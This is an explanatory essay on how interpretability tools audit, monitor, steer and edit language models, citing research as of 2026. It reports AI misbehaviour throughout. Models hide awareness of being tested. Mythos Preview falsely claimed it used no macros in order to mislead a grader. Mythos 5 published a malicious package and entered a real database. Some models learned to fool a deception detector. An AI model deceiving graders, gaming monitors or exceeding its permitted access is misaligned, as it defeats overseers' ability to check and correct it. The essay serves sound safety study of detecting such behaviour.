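An audit can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this until Anthropic's researchers steered its activations away from the idea of being tested. Nanda emphasises that the steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that nobody could have studied the problem a year earlier, when models were worse at recognising tests.

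With steering, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases, so the earlier score of zero was unreliable. The 8% figure is less useful for estimating how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the steering may change more than the model's belief about being tested.

Making tests more realistic is the obvious alternative to steering a model's activations. Google DeepMind's team, in a companion piece to its vision statement, expects this to help in the short term but eventually fail, as models learn to recognize even the more realistic tests. Steering has different weaknesses, so it can still work when realistic tests no longer do.

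### Suspicions that Opus 4.6 didn't mention

Developers also need to know when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

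To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if a grading model classified at least one description as referring to a test. As a control, they used 50 transcripts of Anthropic's employees working with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Two of these (4%) met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests.

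The team then applied the measure to 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. The blackmail evaluation was the only one where it wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected when they made a situation seem more or less like a test. In six evaluations, steering the activations towards "this is a test" raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. The team also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. A chemistry question, for instance, became a request for help from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

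These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages aren't probabilities. If only 20 tokens in a response of 4,000 reflected a suspicion, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 22% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate of written suspicions. Even tokens right next to a written suspicion often had descriptions that didn't mention it.

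Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work as well, but it might then notice clues that it had missed at the time, or answer dishonestly. A full representation would show whether the suspicion affected the decision, which neither method can do. Opus 4.6 could have recognised the test but refused to blackmail Kyle for unrelated reasons.

### Russian answers and a rigged calculator

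Before the release of Opus 4.6, the team also used NLAs to find out why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and rarely mentioned any other.

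The model seemed to focus excessively on what the user's native language "really" was. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer accidentally left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is about as useful as a partial view can be, because it helped the team trace a strange behaviour to a cause that developers could remove.

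In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which could have been an attempt to deceive the user. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to hide it. An attribution graph suggested that the model reported 491 because it had worked out that answer before calling the tool and attended to it more than to the tool's result.

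The descriptions were useful here because they suggested what to test. Neither explanation depended on them alone, which is sensible because NLAs produce many false details.

### Watching every conversation

Monitoring has to be much cheaper than auditing, because it covers everything a model does. The cheapest monitor of a model's internals is a linear probe, which computes

score = w · h + b

for an activation h, using a learned direction w and offset b, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In a model with Kimi K3's dimensions, a probe at one layer needs 7,168 multiplications per token, while the model itself uses 104 billion weights. The probe therefore adds less than one part in 14 million to the computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so it takes roughly 500 times as much computation as the model spent on that token.

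Google DeepMind's team wants to monitor models with probes first, then check whatever they flag with methods that need more compute. It cites Cunningham and coauthors, who showed that monitors using a model's activations can detect misuse of frontier models well. Probes also did better than SAEs at this in the team's own 2025 comparison. Detecting deception is harder, partly because it is unclear what should count as an example of it.

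A 2026 search by Anthropic shows how much money layering can save. The company was checking whether its models had reached the internet during tests that should have been offline. A first scan of 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Both layers examined text rather than activations. Using an NLA to describe 50 activations in every transcript would have cost about $60 million, at the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier for smaller models. Doing so only for the flagged transcripts would have cost about $1.2 million.

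Most monitoring today relies on what models write, including their reasoning. Lindsey worries that this monitoring will miss more as newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where Claude Mythos Preview's written output did not explain its behavior. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts in some programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

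Google DeepMind's team expects a bigger change if developers move to models that reason in vectors instead of words. People could then no longer read the reasoning directly and would need interpretability tools to translate it.

A full representation would probably improve monitoring less than auditing. It would be far too large to consult for every token, and monitoring well doesn't require explaining the whole model. But it could help people build better probes by showing which internal signal precedes a harmful action and when one occurs without the other.

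### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

After an incident, investigators usually want to know whether the model meant to do harm or was confused. Google DeepMind's team points out that a malicious model would justify raising the alarm and making a thorough fix, while a confused one may need only ordinary repairs.

Anthropic's assessment of four cybersecurity incidents shows how hard the question can be. The most worrying occurred during a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find secret data on a fictional company's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

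Mythos 5 wrote again and again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first accepted this, and its July 2026 report described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It later said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its second investigation combined several methods:

| What the investigators did | What they found |
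|---|---|
| Showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own | The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems; during the incident, the model clearly did so in about 1% of its steps |
| Paused the incident and asked whether the actions might do real harm | It admitted this 13% of the time, and 27% when told that the answer was private |
| Added evidence of a real system just before it committed to the upload, then reran it | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
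| Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Read its activations | Weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state |

For the last row, the investigators used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. The T-lens gives only a score for each word, and NLAs can invent details, so Anthropic treated a concept as meaningful evidence when both methods pointed to it.

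Anthropic concluded, mostly from the behavioural experiments, that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The activations supported the conclusion but would not have been enough on their own.

The investigators also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single cause. The bias has decreased in newer models, and they suspect this is because the training environments changed. When they tested their monitors on the incidents, new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. However, no single kind of monitor is enough, because a model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

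A full representation could show whether the model had represented the internet as real and disregarded this, or had never concluded that it was real. It might not show how the model came to be that way. Weights don't record the training that produced them, so investigators would still need the training data or earlier versions of the model. Similarly, the team could explain the Russian answers only once it found the faulty examples.

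The need for such investigations is growing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended limits and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in such investigations.

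### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

In each success so far, someone started with a suspicious behaviour or a particular hypothesis and needed to understand only the relevant parts of the model. Showing that a model has no harmful mechanism requires understanding all the other parts as well.

Suppose there is a probability p that a model has a harmful mechanism, and an audit would find it with probability c. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining risk is

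p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 10%, and the audit also raises a false alarm for one clean model in 1,000, the results are very different for the two outcomes:

| Chance of finding an existing mechanism (c) | Risk after finding nothing | Probability that a finding is real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 96% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99% |

An audit that would miss four out of five harmful mechanisms can still provide strong evidence when it finds one, although finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has none. A finding is convincing only if false alarms are rare. If they occurred for 5% of clean models, the 96% in the first row would fall to 31%. This is why investigators confirm their findings with interventions or other methods.

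A representation has to be extremely complete before auditors can use it to rule much out. In Transluce's study, about 100 neurons were enough to control a simple choice between singular and plural verbs. If an account of K3 covered 99.9% of its neurons, the other 254,000 could hold more than 2,500 circuits of that size. A harmful mechanism might also respond only to a rare trigger that no test text contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model may be unable to put such a trigger into words, in which case an NLA could miss it even when it is active. Mathematical proofs of performance would cover every input, but so far they exist only for tiny networks.

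Practice audits usually test only the easier half of the problem, which is finding something that every team already knows or suspects is there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a better design to study models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five models, only some of which hid anything, so the auditors also had to recognize the ones that hid nothing.

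### Can interpretability find deceptive AI?

A deceptive model would try to look harmless in every test of its behaviour, so some researchers hoped that reading its internals would give a definite answer. In the same talk, Nanda argues against counting on this. He says that reverse-engineering a whole model to be certain that it contains no deception is too narrow a goal, and he no longer sees a path to such deep understanding. Without that understanding, a search that finds no deception may have missed it.

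Nanda's team at Google DeepMind agrees that interpretability is rarely complete or precise. The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering enough evidence about one suspicious action instead of trying to prove that a whole model is safe.

Interpretability can be useful even when it is unreliable, if it fails in different cases from other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a method that examines models' internals misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 5% of deceptive models pass both. But if the second method misses every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing.

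There is some evidence that examining a model's activations can reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Sonnet 4.5 passed the behavioural tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and changing its activations exposed the problem. But an NLA starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it could share some of that model's blind spots.

Lindsey reports that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

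Auditing games could measure the overlap, because the organisers know which models were trained to misbehave. In a 2026 game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and tested whether its audits would catch them. The models were not trained to hide the sabotage, so catching them is a minimum requirement. A game in which the models also try to fool the auditors would better show whether audits can catch deceptive AI.

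## How would it help people change models and learn from them?

An audit may show that a model flatters its users, but the developers still have to fix it. They usually rewrite its instructions or train it further, and neither requires knowing what happens inside. Interpretability also lets them push the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs, change selected weights, or watch what the model is learning during training. People have also learned a few things from models by looking inside them. Nearly everything that works so far uses a very small part of a model.

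### Steering with a persona vector

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Runjin Chen and coauthors introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the recipe:

1. Prompt the model to answer questions with the trait, then without it.
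2. Average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers in each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector v.
4. While the model runs, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and its average activation is (5, 2) for sycophantic answers and (1, 2) for the others. Then v is (4, 0), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (2, 3) becomes (4, 3). A negative α makes the model less sycophantic.

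Zeng and colleagues tested steering on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It had the largest effect on traits that the models rarely show by default, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. It hardly changed the nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, which were already strong. This is partly because scores stop at 100, so a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points.

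The recipe failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers, which left nothing to average. The team then took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it also worked in the original, although the model still sometimes refused in its written reasoning. So failing to find a direction doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Side effects

Steering for one behaviour usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours in three open models with up to 12 billion weights. They steered about 50 behaviours in each model at several strengths, and another language model scored the answers for all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. A typical steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target, or 33% to 50% of the others. The median significant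 effect was only 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in these effects. Steering a model towards showing more initiative will probably also make its explanations longer.

Checking whether two vectors point in similar directions is a limited way to predict side effects, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, even when their effects on each other differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No similarity measure explained more than 23% of the variation in side effects. The team made better predictions by learning how activations at one layer relate to those at a later one, then applying a linear probe for each behaviour at the later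 layer. This method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68–78% of the time, without steering the model. That is accurate enough to help choose which side effects to test for, but the tests are still necessary.

Side effects also occur when developers apply a persona vector during training, a method called preventative steering. For example, developers may have to fine-tune a model on data that would make it sycophantic. If they add the sycophancy vector during training, the activations already express the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. They remove the vector after training.

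Earlier work recommended this method because it preserved general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, but also tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72% to 4%, while the model still scored 77% for hallucination. The vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. This improvement was unintended, and probably occurred because the training data had damaged the model's refusals and the vector counteracted that. On Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks rose from 8% to 12% with the sycophancy vector. Each result comes from a single run, so this smaller change could be noise.

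### Is steering better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Prompting changes a model's input, fine-tuning changes its weights, and steering changes its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as local and reversible, because the weights don't change. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering continuously, which is hard to do with a prompt.

These are real advantages, but steering usually does more damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring how well each made the model express a concept and what else it changed. These are some of their results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2:

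| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (fewer concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The method in the last row uses the same kind of vector as persona vectors, and it had the smallest gain and lost the most fluency. The best steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but its answers were less relevant. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in mathematics and safety, no steering method beat the prompt on effectiveness without causing more harm elsewhere. The ranking might differ for character traits, since the concepts in this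 test came from labels of SAE entries.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied how prompts change activations and built A-PSR, a method that imitates these changes. A prompt affects some tokens much more than others, so A-PSR adjusts its strength at each token. It compared well with prompting on persona steering, but prompting was better for complex instructions.

For most purposes, then, asking the model is still the best way to change its behaviour. Steering is more useful when the request itself would interfere with the result. For example, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it isn't being tested could make it more likely to treat the situation as a test, but Anthropic's researchers could instead subtract the representation of being tested from its activations.

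### Editing facts and removing them

Steering ends when the software stops adding the vector, while an edit to the weights is permanent. ROME calculates the change needed for one new fact. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which developers train on examples of the behaviour they want but update only a chosen set of weights w:

w_new = w − η · ∇L(w)

Here L is the error on the examples, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The chosen weights can belong to a few neurons or to a whole layer, and the rest stay frozen.

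Editing works less well in practice than early tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that methods with a reported success rate of about 97% succeeded only 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering. Earlier tests gave the model the correct beginning of each answer and cut the output off at the right length, so a model could pass without being able to produce the answer on its own. The methods also broke down when researchers made 1,000 edits in a row.

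Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. It is hard to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this by retraining models on some of the removed facts, then asking about other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

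Removed knowledge can even return by accident. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* examined models after unlearning that was designed to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding their weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised this to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid it. The study tested methods available in 2024, and newer ones may do better, but its results show why a refusal to answer is poor evidence of removal.

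### A villain in the training data

Developers might avoid some repairs if they could see during training that a model was learning the wrong thing. The best example concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and coauthors discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect as training on insecure code. For example, after training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

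The team used an SAE with 2.1 million entries to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this training. They took the 1,000 entries that had become most active, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

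This suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from its original training text. Acting like a villain makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice plausibly strengthens the villain character and its other habits.

Monitoring the feature could also give developers a reason to inspect their training data before tests detect misalignment. The team varied the proportion of incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect and the misalignment tests still gave a score of zero.

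It is less clear that this would work for a problem nobody has seen before. The team found the feature by comparing models they already knew were misaligned. When they used only activations on the training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that rose most, but someone would have had to recognise it as the dangerous one. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% without using interpretability.

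*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Researchers would have to train a model without such stories to find out whether the stories cause the misalignment.

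### Rewarding a model for what a probe sees

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) went beyond monitoring features and used a model's activations to decide what training should reward. The Goodfire team wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is expensive, so they checked only a limited set of answers this way and trained probes to predict the results from Gemma's activations.

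One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate how good the retraction or correction is, and reinforcement learning uses their estimates as part of the reward.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 came from retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after it had retracted or corrected something. The original Gemma, without this training, still achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same alarms and corrections. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a large model check every claim. However, the same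 large model provided the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that the large model makes consistently.

Training a model against a readout can also make the readout unreliable. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and a probe catches 90 of them. Developers then train the model until the probe catches only 9. They can't tell from that result whether the model now makes just 10 false claims, or still makes 100 and represents 91 of them in a way that the probe can't recognise.

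*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, raises this concern about Goodfire's work and calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the trained model's text. The trained model can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. They found no sign of evasion, but acknowledge that longer training might produce it.

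Even if the copy is frozen, the model could still learn to write text that fools the probe. When other researchers trained a coding model against a deception detector, some of the resulting models had changed their internal representations and others wrote justifications that got past the detector. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model prevented both.

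People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether to pursue this research. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the technique might help a lot, that only research can show whether it does, and that it poses no immediate risk because it would be too awkward to add to current frontier training. A commenter on the same post objects to selling it to frontier companies, because developers need interpretability as a "held-out test set", a check that has never been used in training. Developers could train on some readouts and reserve others for audits, but this works only if training on one readout leaves the others reliable, which they would have to test.

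Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes a different long-term aim, which is to work out what a model would learn from each training example and change that directly, so that developers don't have to penalise bad thoughts after they appear. The LessWrong post leaves open whether this difference is enough to avoid the problem.

### Chess, Alzheimer's disease and antibodies

A model may have learned something that people don't know. Amodei points out that AI predicts DNA and protein data well, but often through patterns people struggle to understand, so the predictions bring no biological insight.

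The clearest success comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and coauthors (2023) looked for directions in its activations that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from plausible ones it rejects. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already contain. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones. With so few players, ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement, but the result is still direct evidence that people can learn from a model's internals.

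Goodfire and the company Prima Mente looked for new medical knowledge in Pleiades, a model of DNA and its chemical markings that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. They concluded that Pleiades relied heavily on the length of the DNA fragments, and proposed fragment length as a new kind of biomarker, or measurable sign of the disease. Two of Goodfire's founders discuss the work in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Laboratories can measure fragment length without Pleiades, so they can test the finding directly. It would have to hold up in new groups of patients before doctors could rely on it.

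In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate antibodies as sequences of amino acids. They trained ordinary SAEs on a model with 17 million weights and found entries that accurately indicated which gene a part of the antibody came from. But strengthening these entries didn't reliably make the model produce more antibodies with that gene. Some of the entries probably marked a position in the sequence that usually goes with the gene.

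An SAE that puts its most general entries first worked better for steering, although its entries were harder to interpret. Strengthening one entry steadily increased the share of antibodies with the chosen gene, and strengthening another reduced it. Similar experiments worked in two more antibody models. The team checked the new sequences only with other software, so we can't tell from this study whether they would work as antibodies. Biologists already knew about the genes, so the result is a step towards designing antibodies rather than a discovery about them.

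None of these models was trained on ordinary text. A language model can write down much of what it has learned, so people can usually get it by asking. Looking inside the model would be most useful for knowledge that it uses but can't put into words, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition.

### Three things nobody can do yet

A full representation would let developers rewrite a model as ordinary software. They could test each part separately, delete what they don't need and fix an error by changing a few lines. Nanda, Chan and colleagues came close for the tiny network that does modular addition by replacing most of its neurons with formulas. No readable substitute for a language model is good enough to replace it yet, and the software would also need an enormous database of facts. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* proposes a more modest kind of debugging. Before OpenAI released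 an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, expert testers had noticed that it felt "off", and better tools might have helped them trace that impression to a specific change and its cause.

Removing one ability without affecting others may be impossible, even with a full representation. Suppose developers want a model that can't write fraudulent emails. Most of the skills involved, such as sounding polite and imitating a company's style, are also needed for honest emails. Deleting them would make the model much less useful, but a user could combine them to write fraudulent emails if they stayed. A single dangerous fact would be easier to remove, because a full representation would show everywhere the model stores it. The model might still be able to infer the fact from other information it stores.

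Amodei says opaque models are ruled out for decisions such as mortgages, where the law requires an explanation. US lenders, for example, have to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons. A legally adequate explanation would have to cover everything that mattered to the decision, though not the whole model. An attribution graph can't guarantee that coverage, and several explanations may fit the same decision equally well. For now, a lender could use a language model to extract figures from documents and a simple formula to make the decision. The explanation would then come from the formula, although someone would still have to check the figures.

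### How much of the model each use needs

Nanda concludes from the case of Sonnet 4.5 that aiming for near-complete understanding had been useless. That may be fair for steering, but other uses require much more. From least to most complete, they need roughly the following:

| Use | What people need to understand | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a trait | One direction, plus tests for side effects | Works, but prompting is usually better |
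| Screening training data | A few features that rise when the data is bad | Works in experiments on known problems |
| Rewarding truthful answers | Reliable probes, plus a separate check that training hasn't spoiled them | Works in one model, with no evasion found so far |
| Learning from a model | One pattern that people can test without the model | Confirmed with chess players; no new antibody biology yet |
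| Editing a fact | Where the model uses the fact, and what else depends on it | Unreliable in realistic tests |
| Explaining a decision legally | Everything that mattered to that decision | Not achieved |
| Removing knowledge or an ability | Every way the model could store or reconstruct it | Not achieved; removed knowledge often returns |
| Rewriting the model as software | The whole model | Achieved only for parts of tiny networks |
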